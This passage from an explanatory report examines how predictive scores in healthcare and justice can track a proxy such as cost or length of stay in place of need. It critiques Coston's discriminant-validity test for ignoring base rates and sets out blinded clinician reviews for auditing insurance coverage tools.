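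Like cost, a count of chronic conditions is a proxy. Patients have to see a doctor to get a diagnosis, so access to care affects both measures. Obermeyer and colleagues concede this in their playbook, and claim only that the bias in such measures is far smaller than the bias in cost.

The objection probably strengthens the 2019 audit's finding. If Black patients have less access to care, their records are likely to miss more of their illnesses. Suppose doctors had recorded 80% of Black patients' conditions and 90% of white patients'. The counts of 4.8 and 3.8 would then represent 6.0 and 4.2 actual conditions, and the gap would be almost twice as large. Even with complete records for Black patients, white patients' records would have to miss at least a fifth of their conditions to remove the gap.

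Blood pressure readings and blood tests measure severity, which a simple count of illnesses ignores, but only for patients who come in. If Black patients tended to come in only when they were very ill, the readings would exaggerate the gap. But the readings and the illness counts mostly agreed, and because they have different weaknesses, it is hard to attribute the gap to the weaknesses of either measure.

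The objection that need differs from capacity to benefit is harder to answer. Obermeyer and colleagues say that health systems assume the neediest patients will benefit most, an assumption that was false in the invented competition for one place. The audit tests neither that assumption nor the programme's effects. A health system could learn more by offering places at random among patients with similar scores and comparing outcomes between those who got a place and those who did not.

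An explicit focus on benefit can also go wrong. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* describes an algorithm that predicted how long patients would stay in a hospital. The hospital planned to free up beds faster by assigning case managers to patients with short predicted stays. The algorithm associated poorer areas with longer stays, so using it would have directed case managers away from patients who lived there. The project ended before deployment.

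A rise in the Black share of selected patients does not prove that the programme improved. In *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, Coots, Linn and colleagues (2025) examined seven disputed healthcare algorithms and found that popular ways of making them fairer can worsen outcomes for people of every racial and ethnic group. They recommend judging an algorithm by those outcomes. On that view, the 2019 audit is good evidence that selecting patients by the cost label picked the wrong people for a programme based on illness, but weaker evidence about who would have benefited most.

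### Cost-based targeting in 2025 and 2026

It is unclear how many US care programmes still choose patients by predicted cost, but the practice clearly continued after the audit. The California Department of Health Care Services' *Risk Stratification, Segmentation, and Tiering Transparency Document Summary* (December 2025) lists "a narrow focus on cost or utilization" among the problems with how health plans identify risk in Medi-Cal. Medi-Cal is California's version of Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes.

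Cost also remains a common test of whether a risk model works. The trade publication Managed Healthcare Executive (2025) reported that a new AI model had produced "more distinct and accurate risk groups" than CMS-HCC, the model Medicare uses to adjust its payments to private plans. Part of the evidence was that people in the new model's high-risk group cost an average of $31,078 a year, compared with $22,219 for the older model's. That result is useful to an insurer planning its budget, but it doesn't show that the new model found sicker patients. The article still suggests using such models to find people who need early intervention.

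Some criticism of the practice comes from people who want to save money. *Preventing Tomorrow’s High-Cost Claims* (2025), a commentary on Medicaid data for 13.1 million people, found that spending on the most expensive patients fell by 41.6% in 2019, while spending on a larger "rising-risk" group nearly doubled. Many people are expensive for only one year, so a programme that enrolled them could easily be credited with a fall that would have happened anyway. The commentary recommends targeting the rising-risk group instead to contain costs.

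For some decisions, expected cost is the right quantity to predict. The American Academy of Actuaries (2026) describes how states use risk adjustment to set the payments that Medicaid plans receive for their members. A plan whose members will need more expensive care should get more money. The mismatch arises when someone uses a score suited to this purpose to decide which patients get a nurse.

California is replacing its health plans' various methods with a single statewide tool that predicts several outcomes, including hospital admissions, new diagnoses and housing instability. It also predicts underuse of care, such as missing a follow-up visit that a patient's condition calls for. The state's *RSST Transparency Document* (2025) explains that people with unmet needs can look "low risk" in other models because they use so little care. One of the underuse outcomes is having no medical or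 pharmacy claims, so the new tool can flag people whom a cost forecast would rank near the bottom. Anyone at high risk in at least one area counts as high-risk overall, up to a limit of about 10% of members statewide. The state planned to require health plans to assess these members from July 2026 at the earliest.

The state checks what share of the people who had a bad outcome the tool had flagged in advance, and wants each group's share to be at least 80% of the statewide average. But the check counts only outcomes that appear in the state's data. If someone has diabetes that no doctor has diagnosed, the tool can fail to flag her without the check counting a miss. To find such cases, the state would have to examine a random sample of people the tool rated low-risk, including some who rarely see a doctor.

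## Testing whether the score follows something it must not

Because nursing facilities charge by the day, a length-of-stay forecast may track what a patient will cost her insurer more closely than it tracks her need for skilled care. Comparing the forecast with a clinical measure of need shows how well it tracks need, but not whether it tracks cost even better.

In 2026, Coston designed a test for whether a score follows something it must not, as a way to check discriminant validity. The reviewer names at least one *permissible proxy* and one *impermissible proxy*. A permissible proxy is a recorded outcome that can acceptably stand in for what the decision is about, and an impermissible proxy is an outcome the score should not mainly predict. The score passes if it predicts the permissible proxies better than the impermissible ones.

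The permissible and impermissible outcomes often overlap, so a score that predicts one will normally predict the other to some extent. Depression and chronic pain often occur together, for example, so a good test for depression will pick out many people in pain. This is a problem if the test predicts pain better than depression, because the best treatment may differ. Ideally a reviewer would set a limit in advance on how well the test may predict pain, but she will seldom know what that limit should be. She therefore compares how well the test predicts each outcome.

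### The steps of the test

The test works with yes-or-no outcomes and has four steps:

1. *Recalibrate the score separately for each outcome.* A score trained on grades isn't a probability of anything else. On cases set aside for the purpose, the reviewer fits the curve P(outcome | s) = 1 / (1 + exp(A × s + B)), where s is the score, with different values of A and B for each outcome. This is called *Platt scaling*.
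2. *Compute each case's loss for each outcome.* The usual choice is the *log loss*, −ln(the probability given to what actually happened). If the recalibrated score gave an event an 80% chance, the loss is 0.22 if the event happened and 1.61 if it didn't.
3. *Compare the losses case by case.* The method depends on how many permissible proxies there are.
4. *Correct for multiple tests*, if there is more than one impermissible outcome.

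When there is one permissible proxy, the reviewer subtracts its loss from the impermissible outcome's loss in every case, so a positive difference favours a pass. If the differences look normally distributed, she can use a t-test. Otherwise she uses the *Wilcoxon signed-rank test*, which ranks the differences from smallest to largest, ignoring their signs, then gives each rank the sign of its difference and adds up the results. For example, differences of 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and −0.1 have ranks 4, 3, 2 and 1, so the sum is 4 + 3 + 2 − 1 = 8, out of a possible 10.

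When there are several permissible proxies, she ranks the losses within each case, giving rank 1 to the lowest. With three permissible proxies and one impermissible outcome, the impermissible outcome's rank will average 2.5 if the losses are interchangeable. The score passes if the average is significantly higher. To judge significance, she shuffles the losses within each case many times and counts how often the shuffled average is at least as high as the real one.

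For the last step, Coston recommends setting the order of the tests beforehand. Each test uses the ordinary threshold of 0.05 until one fails, after which the remaining tests must meet a stricter threshold. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides 0.05 by the number of tests.

The test assumes that the score predicts the impermissible outcome at least as well as the permissible one, unless the data show otherwise. If the method works as intended, a score for which this is true will pass at most one time in twenty, so a pass is evidence in the score's favour. A failure is inconclusive, because the sample may be too small. Suppose a score predicts the permissible outcome better by an average of 0.03, and the differences in individual cases have a standard deviation of 0.25. It would pass only about one time in five with 50 cases, but about four times in five with 430. The developer still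 has to produce the evidence, so an inconclusive result is not a reason to approve the tool.

### Law-school admissions

Coston imagined a law school that wants to admit students who will do well. She trained a simple model on real student records, using admission-test scores and undergraduate grades to predict whether a student's first-year grades would be above the median. The permissible proxies were first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. The impermissible outcomes were race, recorded as white or non-white, and gender.

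| Outcome | AUC of the model's score |
|---|---|
| First-year grades | 0.63 |
| Final grades | 0.65 |
| Passing the bar exam | 0.76 |
| Race | 0.89 |
| Gender | 0.50 |

The model passed for gender (p-value about 0), which was the worst predicted of the four outcomes for 45.7% of students and the best predicted for 2.4%. It failed for race (p-value about 1), which was the best predicted for 91% of students and the worst for 5%.

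Another model used adversarial training, in which one network is trained to predict students' race from a second network's representation of their records, and the second is trained to make that prediction difficult. The AUC for race fell to 0.64. This was slightly below the AUC for the bar exam (0.65) but still above those for first-year grades (0.60) and final grades (0.62), and this model also failed the test.

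Skipping the recalibration reversed the original model's result for race. With recalibration, the average loss was 0.50 higher for grades than for race. Without it, the loss was 0.03 lower for grades, so the score passed. An unscrupulous or careless vendor could therefore pass the test by skipping the recalibration.

Many non-white students' records are missing from the data, and a student's grades and bar result may depend on which school she attended. Coston acknowledges this second problem, a form of decision dependency, but did not have the data to correct it.

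### COMPAS, age and race

For the second case, Coston tested the 1-to-10 scores that COMPAS gave defendants in Broward County, Florida. The permissible proxy was re-arrest within two years, despite its weaknesses as a record of crime. Coston checked whether the scores predicted re-arrest better than they identified defendants under 25. A court may be allowed to consider age, but a score that does little more than identify young people gives the court little information beyond a defendant's birth date.

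COMPAS failed the test for age, with a p-value of about 1. Its score had an AUC of 0.70 for re-arrest and 0.69 for being under 25, a difference too small to interpret without a formal test.

For race, the p-value was 0.0255, which would pass a single test at 0.05. But the age test had already failed, and the corrected threshold for two tests was 0.025. COMPAS would have passed if race had come first in the planned order. The appendices list the same comparison as a clear pass with a p-value of about 0, so the borderline result needs checking before anyone relies on it. The data also have selective labels, because they cover only defendants who had the opportunity to reoffend.

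### What a score with no information would do

The test has a serious weakness when the outcomes differ in how common they are. Suppose a score is pure noise. After recalibration, it gives everyone the outcome's *base rate*, its overall share of cases. If that share is p, the average log loss is

H(p) = −[p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)]

This baseline is highest when half the cases have the outcome and falls as the outcome becomes rarer or more common. The defendants' base rates come from *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, by the investigative news organisation ProPublica, and from *Demo*, a worked example from the software library Responsibly that uses the same 6,172 defendants.

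| Outcome | Share of cases | Baseline log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Law students with above-median grades | 50% | 0.693 |
| White law students | 93% | 0.254 |
| Law students with high family incomes | 8% | 0.279 |
| Defendants re-arrested within two years | 46% | 0.689 |
| Defendants under 25 | 22% | 0.525 |
| Black defendants | 51% | 0.693 |

A meaningless score would therefore appear to predict race much better than grades, with a loss 0.44 lower. (The gap is 0.47 if 94% of the students are white, a figure that also appears in the study.) Coston found a gap of 0.50, so nearly all of it could come from base rates.

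The ranks have the same problem. Assume that 91% of students pass the bar, that 57% belong to the larger gender group, and that the outcomes are unrelated to one another. These shares are estimates from the study's accuracy figures. A noise score gives every student a 93% chance of being white, so the loss for race is 0.07 for each white student. Her loss is at least 0.09 for the bar exam and 0.69 for each measure of grades, which makes race her best-predicted outcome. The same calculation for every kind of student gives these results:

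| | Score in the study | Noise score |
|---|---|---|
| Race is the best-predicted outcome | 91% | 93% |
| Race is the worst-predicted outcome | 5% | 7% |
| Gender is the best-predicted outcome | 2.4% | 5% |
| Gender is the worst-predicted outcome | 45.7% | 39% |

The noise score fails for race and passes for gender, as the real score did. Its average rank for gender is about 2.8, above 2.5, although it contains no information about anyone's grades.

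The false pass also contradicts Coston's definition, under which a score should pass only if it predicts *every* permissible proxy better than the impermissible outcome. The noise score's loss is slightly lower for gender (0.68) than for grades (0.69), so it should fail. It passes because the method for several proxies uses only the average rank, and the bar exam, which most students pass, raises that average.

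### Whether the paper answers the problem

Coston discusses base rates only as a reason for recalibration, which she says puts the outcomes on the same probability scale. Recalibration does prevent a score centred on 50% from looking bad at predicting race just because most students are white. But it does so by moving those forecasts up to about 93%, which lowers the loss for race even if the score contains no information, and the study never subtracts the baseline.

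The study's other checks don't settle the matter either. Replacing log loss with the *Brier score*, the average squared error of the forecasts, gave the same verdicts. But the Brier score also depends on base rates, as *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2025) explains. Forecasting the base rate for everyone gives a Brier score of 0.25 for an outcome present in half of cases and 0.09 for one present in 10% or 90%. For grades and race, these baseline scores differ by about 0.185, close to the study's gap of 0.19.

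In another check, Coston treated final grades as if they were impermissible and confirmed that the model failed. Both grade outcomes had a base rate of about 50%, so this check could not have revealed the problem.

The clearest warning sign is in an appendix. The score barely predicted high family income, with an AUC of 0.54 compared with 0.65 for grades, but it still failed the test because its loss was lower for income than for grades for 92% of students. A noise score would give the same result, because only about 8% of students had high family incomes, and predicting a low probability of high income for everyone produces a small loss for the other 92%.

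### Comparing each loss with its baseline

The remedy is to ask how much of the baseline loss the score removes:

share removed = 1 − (score's average loss / H(p))

A score that is pure noise removes nothing, whatever the base rate. The ratio in brackets is common elsewhere under names such as normalised cross-entropy. *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (2024) notes that it never exceeds 1 for a well-calibrated system. *Predictable Scaling* (2026) explains that industry prefers it to raw log loss because base rates vary between tasks.

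The adjustment supports the original verdicts when applied to the law-school figures. The study's squared errors for grades imply a log loss of about 0.66, and subtracting the gap of 0.50 leaves about 0.16 for race. The score therefore removes roughly 5% of the baseline loss for grades and about a third for race. The AUCs, which do not depend on base rates, also support the verdicts. The model predicted race better than grades and could not predict gender. The test's verdicts were correct here, but a noise score would have produced the same ones.

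The adversarially trained model's failure is harder to interpret. A score of random noise would also have failed, so the result doesn't show that the training achieved nothing. Judging by the AUCs, race was by far the best-predicted outcome without the training, but with it, race was predicted about as well as the bar exam.

After the adjustment, the results no longer show that COMPAS fails the test for age. A noise score's loss would be 0.16 higher for re-arrest than for being under 25, and COMPAS's was 0.14 higher. Relative to these baselines, COMPAS was slightly better at predicting re-arrest than at predicting age. But the margin is small and the AUCs are almost equal, so this isn't a pass either. ProPublica found that age was the strongest predictor of a higher COMPAS score. Defendants under 25 were 2.5 times as likely as middle-aged ones to be rated above low risk, after accounting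 for earlier crimes, later arrests, race and gender.

Anyone repeating the calculation should correct the data first. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), ProPublica applied a two-year cut-off to people who were not re-arrested but not to people who were, which made the re-arrest rate too high. The race comparison is less sensitive to the choice of baseline, because about half of the defendants in these data were re-arrested and about half were Black.

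Two outcomes with the same AUC can have somewhat different shares removed if one is much rarer, so the reviewer should report both measures. If the score predicts one outcome better by AUC and the other better by share removed, she should treat the result as inconclusive.

### A test for a coverage tool

An insurer that wants to use a length-of-stay forecast as evidence of need could run an improved version of this test. The reviewer first picks a day on which the forecast might affect coverage, such as day 17, and defines every outcome in yes-or-no terms:

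| Outcome | Role in the test | Where the data come from |
|---|---|---|
| The patient still met every Medicare condition for skilled nursing on day 17 | Permissible | Clinicians' review of her chart |
| She needed a listed skilled service, such as intravenous feeding, on day 17 | Permissible, but misses some patients | Orders and nursing notes |
| Her stay cost the insurer more than a set amount | Impermissible | Payment records |
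| She had good prospects of recovery | Impermissible | Therapists' assessments at admission |
| She was well enough to leave but had no aide or care-home place | Impermissible | Discharge notes |
| She belonged to a particular racial group | Impermissible | Enrolment records |

Recovery is on the list because Medicare's rules say that restoration potential cannot be the deciding factor. A clinician may still consider it, just as a court may consider age. The departure date is the model's label, but it is not listed as a permissible outcome because the test is meant to check whether the forecast reflects anything more than when people leave.

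The reviewer should measure cost by recorded payments, because the insurer's own estimate may come from the same forecast, which would then predict it almost perfectly. She can also avoid the base-rate problem by setting the threshold for "expensive" so that the share of expensive patients matches the share who still needed care. This makes the baselines equal, so a difference in base rates no longer biases the signed-rank comparison. She has to commit to this rule before checking how well the score predicts either outcome.

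She can't choose the share of patients in each racial group or the share with blocked discharges. For these outcomes, she compares the fractions of baseline loss removed, and estimates the uncertainty by resampling the patients a few thousand times and repeating the calculation. She should make each comparison separately for every permissible outcome and require the score to pass all of them, because an average could hide a failure, as it did with gender. This requirement needs no statistical correction because it only makes passing harder, but testing several impermissible outcomes still needs one.

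These invented results show why the baseline matters:

| Outcome | Share of patients | Baseline loss | Score's loss | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still met Medicare's conditions | 50% | 0.693 | 0.624 | 10% |
| Expensive stay | 50% | 0.693 | 0.485 | 30% |
| Discharge blocked | 10% | 0.325 | 0.309 | 5% |

The forecast predicts blocked discharges worst of all the outcomes. Their raw loss is the lowest only because they are uncommon. The main concern is cost, because the forecast removes three times as much of the loss for cost as for need.

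The forecast may predict cost so much better than need because both the forecast and the bill follow the number of days a patient stays, which depends on more than need. The insurer could reply that sicker patients stay longer and therefore cost more, so any good measure of need would also predict cost. This is a weaker explanation because it doesn't account for the gap between the two predictions. The insurer could also try to show from the chart reviews that patients usually leave when their need ends, but if that were true, the forecast should have predicted need better.

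Getting the data is harder than running the statistics. Each patient's record must include the forecast as staff first saw it, not a later update. The sample has to be random and should include patients whose coverage ended before day 17. If patients had already left, clinicians need records from after their departure to judge whether they still needed care. Payments also reflect past refusals, so the reviewer should repeat the cost comparison among patients whose coverage was not cut short, though these patients may differ from the rest.

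The reviewer would need about 430 charts to detect a difference of 0.03 four times out of five, again assuming a standard deviation of 0.25. Setting aside another 430 for recalibration would double the work, but she can instead split the original 430 in half and use each half to recalibrate the score for the other.

Before looking at the real result, she should shuffle the scores among the patients and run the whole test on the shuffled scores, several hundred times. A shuffled score is noise, so it should not consistently favor any outcome, and it should pass no more often than the threshold allows. This check takes minutes and would have revealed the base-rate problem in the law-school data.

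The test covers only the impermissible outcomes that someone thought to name, and a score can pass it while predicting need poorly. In a large enough sample, a score that reduced the loss by 2% for need and not at all for any other outcome would pass, but it would be almost useless for deciding an individual patient's coverage.

When a score fails, Coston advises developers to reconsider the choice of target, the limits of the data and whether the task suits prediction. She warns against adjusting inputs or proxies until the model passes. If the insurer submits a revised model, the reviewer should count the earlier attempts when correcting for multiple tests, and test it on charts the developers have not seen.

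## Reviewing sampled cases against the criterion before deployment

Finding that a score follows cost does not establish how many patients it would wrongly refuse. To estimate that number, an organisation can run the tool on real cases without using its scores to decide them, then ask clinicians who cannot see the scores to apply the governing criterion to a sample. This is slower than comparing scores with measures already on record.

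### Running the tool silently

In a silent run, sometimes called shadow mode, the software scores new cases as they arrive, but nobody deciding those cases sees the scores. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one at a children's hospital in Toronto, where a model read ultrasound images of infants with swollen kidneys and predicted which kidneys would need surgery. Its AUC was 0.90 on past images but 0.50, no better than guessing, on new patients between August and December 2020. During that period, the model flagged every kidney.

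Much of the trouble arose because the original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. Saving the new images as JPEGs raised the AUC to about 0.85, and a retrained model reached about 0.91 in a second silent run. Testing on the original images could not have exposed the fault, and no child's treatment depended on the model while it was broken.

However, the team compared the predictions with whether surgeons had operated. If some of the kidneys they operated on would have recovered without surgery, a model that predicted those operations would still have looked correct. *AI as an intervention* describes silent trials as measuring a more immediate outcome that is correlated with the one of interest. A silent trial tests only whether the model predicts the label, unless someone also reviews cases against the criterion.

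Silent evaluation also varies in practice. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a 2026 review by Tikhomirov and colleagues that found no formal guidance for it in health care. If a vendor says it has "run the tool silently", the buyer should ask what the vendor compared the scores with.

### Preparing the cases and the rules

The sample should include both cases the tool would flag for denial and cases it would leave alone. The flagged cases show how many people would wrongly lose coverage, and the others show how often the plan would pay for care the rule doesn't cover.

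Clinicians should see each chart as it stood on the day of the decision, without the score, the plan's decision or the date the patient later left. The departure date would reveal the model's label, which might influence their judgment. Flagged and unflagged cases should be reviewed in random order so that clinicians can't use the order to guess which were flagged.

The clinicians also need written rules with a separate line for each of Medicare's four main conditions, because a single box marked "medically necessary" would not show which condition a patient failed to meet.

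*InsClaimBench* (2026), a set of test cases for software that decides insurance claims, takes a similar approach. Its medical example splits a claim into ten yes-or-no judgments and combines them by fixed rules. For example, an exclusion does not block coverage if an exception applies, even when all the exclusion's other requirements are met. But one of the ten judgments is whether expenses are related to the event, reasonable and necessary. Two clinicians could both answer "no" for different reasons and appear to agree, so it would be better to split this judgment into three.

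For each condition, the clinician should record "met", "not met" or "cannot tell", and note the evidence in the chart. A pilot with twenty or thirty charts will usually show which instructions people read differently.

### A worked review

In this invented example, an insurer runs a tool silently on 10,000 cases, each one patient on one day. The tool flags a patient for denial if it predicts that she will leave the facility that day. Clinicians review 300 flagged and 300 unflagged cases, chosen at random.

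| | Flagged for denial | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in the silent run | 1,500 | 8,500 |
| Cases reviewed | 300 | 300 |
| Tool's errors, according to the clinicians | 60 patients met the criterion | 15 patients did not meet it |
| Error rate (95% confidence interval) | 20% (16–25%) | 5% (3–8%) |
| Estimated errors in all cases | 300 wrongly flagged | 425 missed |
| Range implied by the interval | About 240–370 | About 260–690 |

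Each reviewed case in the flagged group represents five cases, while each one in the unflagged group represents about 28. With these weights, the 75 errors found in the 600 reviewed cases give an estimate of 725 errors in all 10,000 cases, or about 7%. Without them, the estimated error rate would be 12.5%.

A simple random sample of 600 would not have needed weighting, but only about 90 of its cases would have been flagged. If 18 of those had met the criterion, the rate would still be 20%, with an interval of about 13% to 29%. Taking equal numbers from each group gives a more precise estimate of wrong denials for the same amount of work.

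Reviewers cannot work out the 300 or the 425 from the tool's accuracy on its own target. Even if every prediction in the silent run had been right, with all 1,500 flagged patients leaving that day and the other 8,500 staying, the clinicians' findings would be the same. Patients leave or stay for reasons other than need, as the eight nursing-home patients did. If patients at another insurer always left on the day their need ended, an equally accurate tool there would make no errors against the criterion.

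Overall agreement with the clinicians can also mislead. The tool's output matches their judgment in about 93% of cases, but one in five of its proposed denials is wrong, and a tool that never flagged anyone would match in 84%. The two error rates should therefore stay separate, especially since a wrong denial takes away a patient's care, while a missed denial costs the insurer money.

Reviewers need to sample small groups separately. If clinicians reviewed 30 flagged patients with dementia and found no wrong flags, the true rate of wrong flags in that group could still be as high as about 10%.

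### When the clinicians disagree

Two clinicians should judge each case independently. These results would fit the example:

| | Flagged sample | Unflagged sample |
|---|---|---|
| Both found the criterion met | 50 | 276 |
| Both found it not met | 225 | 10 |
| They disagreed | 25 | 14 |
| Agreement | 92% | 95% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Disagreements that a panel resolved against the tool | 10 | 5 |

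*Cohen's kappa* adjusts for agreement that would happen by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Nearly everyone in the unflagged sample meets the criterion, so two clinicians who ignored the charts but said "met" as often as these two did would still agree 89% of the time, compared with 67% in the flagged sample. This is why kappa is lower for the unflagged sample even though the clinicians agreed more often there. At least one clinician found the criterion not met in 24 unflagged cases, but both did in only 10 of them.

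An insurer that looks only at the percentage could miss this. For audits of how consistently staff apply medical-necessity criteria, Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Nebraska's *Inter-Rater Reliability* (2024) sets a yearly goal of at least 90% for experienced staff and 85% for staff in their first year. Both samples above would meet a 90% goal. Kappa can be low simply because one answer is rare, so a report should also include the full counts.

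A third clinician or a panel can discuss disagreements, still without seeing the scores. If the disagreements cluster around one condition, the written rule is probably unclear. The organisation should then rewrite it and have the clinicians judge that condition again in every case, not just the disputed ones.

Some cases will stay disputed, and the report should show how much they affect the estimates. The estimate would be 250 wrong flags if none of the 25 disputed flagged cases met the criterion, and 375 if all of them did. For missed cases, the same calculation gives a range of about 280 to 680. Reviewing more cases would not remove these ranges, because they come from disagreement about the rule or the charts.

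Clinicians can also make mistakes, which matter most when the model's errors are rare. Suppose 2% of unflagged patients fail the criterion, but clinicians wrongly fail 3% of those who meet it. The clinicians would report that about 5% fail, and more than half of the model's apparent misses would be clinician mistakes. Rechecking only the reported failures would remove some false alarms but would never find patients whom clinicians wrongly passed. Rechecking a random sample of every type of finding is fairer.

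### A federal review of insurers' denials

The closest precedent for this kind of review examined insurers' decisions rather than software. For HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), coding experts and physicians checked a random sample of 247 requests against Medicare's coverage rules. Fifteen of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers had refused these requests in the first week of June 2019. An estimated 13.3% of the requests these insurers refused that week met the rules (95% confidence interval 8.9% to 19.3%).

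One insurer refused to approve admission to a skilled nursing facility for a patient with infected skin and bedsores, saying that care at home would be enough. The patient could stand for only a few minutes and could no longer walk, even with a rolling walker. Three physicians concluded that the patient needed daily skilled care and met Medicare's requirements.

HHS OIG wrote a structured protocol, defined its key terms, trained the reviewers and tested the protocol before the main review. It also weighted the results to account for different sampling rates. For the two insurers with the most refusals, 50 cases represented 5,177 refusals, while for the nine with the fewest, 120 cases represented 2,514.

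Waiting for appeals would have revealed much less than reviewing a sample of cases. Within three months, the insurers had reversed only about a fifth of their refusals of requests that met the rules.

Anyone copying the design should change three things. First, the investigators sampled only refusals, so they learned nothing about wrong approvals. Second, the coding experts saw the insurers' reasons for refusing. Third, a panel re-examined every request that the first physician found medically necessary, but a finding that a request was unnecessary normally ended the review. The panel could therefore correct wrong findings of necessity more easily than wrong findings that care was unnecessary, which probably lowered the 13.3% figure.

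### Constructed boundary cases

A random sample may contain few patients for whom the model's target and the criterion give clearly different results. A reviewer can construct such cases by taking a record, changing one fact that the criterion depends on or one that influences the target, and running the tool on both versions. Each row below starts from a record that meets all of Medicare's conditions except where noted.

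| Change to the record | Should the coverage finding change? | Result that would reveal a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| A patient who needed only help with meals now needs intravenous feeding | Yes, she now qualifies | The tool still flags her |
| Her need for a nurse falls from every day to twice a week | Yes, she no longer qualifies | The tool leaves her unflagged because similar patients stay for weeks |
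| She stops improving but needs daily skilled therapy to prevent decline | No, she still qualifies | The tool flags her |
| She needs no skilled care, and her home aide cancels | No, she still doesn't qualify | The tool removes its flag because she will stay longer |
| A week passes with no change in her condition or care | No, she still qualifies | The tool flags her because the predicted day has arrived |

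The last pair reflects a real complaint. *Webinar Questions and Answers*, from Acentra Health, which reviews Medicare appeals, explains that patients may have to appeal repeatedly when plans rely on timelines instead of individual clinical review. Since January 2025, a plan that tries to end a patient's coverage again after she wins an appeal has had to state what changed in her condition.

Past appeals can suggest other details to vary. In a presentation on appeals from nursing facilities, Acentra Health links how far patients could walk to physicians' disagreement with insurers' notices. The reviewer should still tie walking distance to a condition in the rule, because someone who can't walk far may need only personal help.

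A reviewer could also ask patients to describe their condition and build cases around whatever the tool's data leave out. For example, if the tool has no field for an infection that began after admission, it will give a patient the same score with or without one. Elstner and Potthast made a similar comparison for loans, using 90 records and matching self-descriptions to classify the ways a record can misrepresent a person.

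Constructed cases can show that a tool can go wrong but not how often it does, so the reviewer should exclude them from the error estimates. The reviewer should also withhold them from the developers, who could otherwise adjust the model to pass them. The reviewer can slip a few clear constructed cases in among the real charts to check whether the clinicians are applying the rules correctly.

### When nobody can observe the criterion

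No chart can show what would have happened to a child if the agency had not investigated. Reviewers can still use *sensitivity analysis* to calculate how much their conclusion depends on these missing outcomes.

Suppose a tool rates 1,000 past calls to a child-welfare hotline as safe to screen out. Workers had screened out 600 of them, and 60 of the children involved (10%) later came to harm. They had investigated the other 400. Without an investigation, anywhere from none to all of those 400 children might have come to harm, so the total harmed if all 1,000 calls had been screened out could be from 60 to 460.

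That range is too wide to be useful. To narrow it, the reviewer can assume a limit on how much the two groups differ. Let Γ be the number of times higher the odds of harm without an investigation were for the investigated children than for the others. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so 10% means odds of 1 to 9.)

| Γ | Risk for investigated children if nobody had investigated | Total harmed among 1,000 children |
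|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 100 |
| 2 | 18% | 133 |
| 3 | 25% | 160 |
| 5 | 36% | 203 |

If the agency would reject a tool that left more than 150 of these children to come to harm, its decision depends on whether Γ exceeds about 2.6. Workers probably investigated the more worrying calls, so Γ = 1 would be too optimistic. To judge which values are plausible, the reviewer can hide an important recorded fact, such as an earlier finding of neglect, and measure the apparent gap between the groups' odds. If hiding that fact produced a gap of only 1.5, an unrecorded fact would have to matter far more to push Γ past 2.6.

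Coston and colleagues recommend models of this kind for predictions about individuals when an unrecorded factor influenced both the past decision and the outcome. These models produce a range for each person instead of a single score.

Sensitivity analysis can also help when a definition is unsettled, as with the four meanings of need in the nurse programme. If a tool agrees with clinicians under only one meaning, it is suitable only if the managers have chosen that meaning.

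### Recent tests of coverage tools

*From Policy to Logic for Efficient and Interpretable Coverage Assessment* (Pokharel, Hassanzadeh and Agrawal, 2026) describes software that does part of this check by finding relevant passages in medical coverage policies and turning them into explicit rules for human reviewers. The paper reports a 4.5% improvement in F1, a common accuracy measure, and 44% lower costs for running the language model, but neither figure measures how often coverage is wrongly denied.

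The *Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus* (2025) collects summaries of independent appeal decisions from California, New York and Medicare. Developers could use the summaries as examples of experts applying coverage rules. But the collection includes only denials that somebody appealed, and a summary may omit details that a clinician would need.

Medicare's WISeR pilot shows how much can remain unknown after a launch. Since 1 January 2026, patients in six states have needed advance approval for more than a dozen procedures. Private technology companies review the requests, using AI among other tools. Hanson (2026), in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, reports that CMS wrote to four of the six companies between January and March about backlogs, missing paperwork and questionable patterns of denials. The companies are paid partly for requests that do not lead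 to a paid claim, although a clinician must review every denial and a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued for the programme's records, and Cohen (2026), in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, describes widespread delays and denials.

*Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarises a study by Neprash and Barnett of the program's first six months. Compared with other states, use of epidural steroid injections fell by about 15% and use of the other targeted services fell by about 20%. The fall may be a success, since these services are generally considered low-value, but it could include patients who met Medicare's rules, and procedure counts cannot show how many. Doctors had not needed permission for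 most of these procedures before, so a silent run, in which no denials took effect, could have compared proposed denials with clinicians' findings while patients continued to receive care.

It is still hard to find a published study in which blinded experts applied a coverage rule to random samples of both the denials and the approvals a tool proposed.

### What checklists ask

Organisations often complete a questionnaire before using a predictive tool. It can expose a mismatch only if it requires them to state the criterion. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (Wang, Landers and colleagues, 2022) includes questions about the label a model is trained to predict. Wang, Landers and colleagues applied the checklist to four models that predict whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. They had concerns about the label in all four because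 readmission measures the use of care rather than the need for it.

| Questionnaire | What it asks about the label | Whether it asks for the criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Bias checklist for readmission models | Whether the target is an appropriate proxy for health outcomes or needs | No, it assumes that outcomes or needs are the standard |
| Silent-trial questions from Kwong and colleagues | Whether clinical practice or the way data are defined has changed | No, though it asks about patients' goals of care |
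| UK government's Data Ethics Framework, as Coston and colleagues described it in 2022 | Nothing about proxy outcomes | It asks about user needs and possible harms |
| Coston and colleagues' outline of a protocol | How the available outcomes differ from what the decision-maker wants to know | Yes, it begins with the decision's objectives and criteria |

An insurer could answer the bias checklist's question in good faith without reading Medicare's regulations or considering whether a patient who has stopped improving still qualifies. The outline from Coston and colleagues would make that omission harder, but it contains no specific request for the legal text, and they said it still needed detailed questions and feedback from practitioners.

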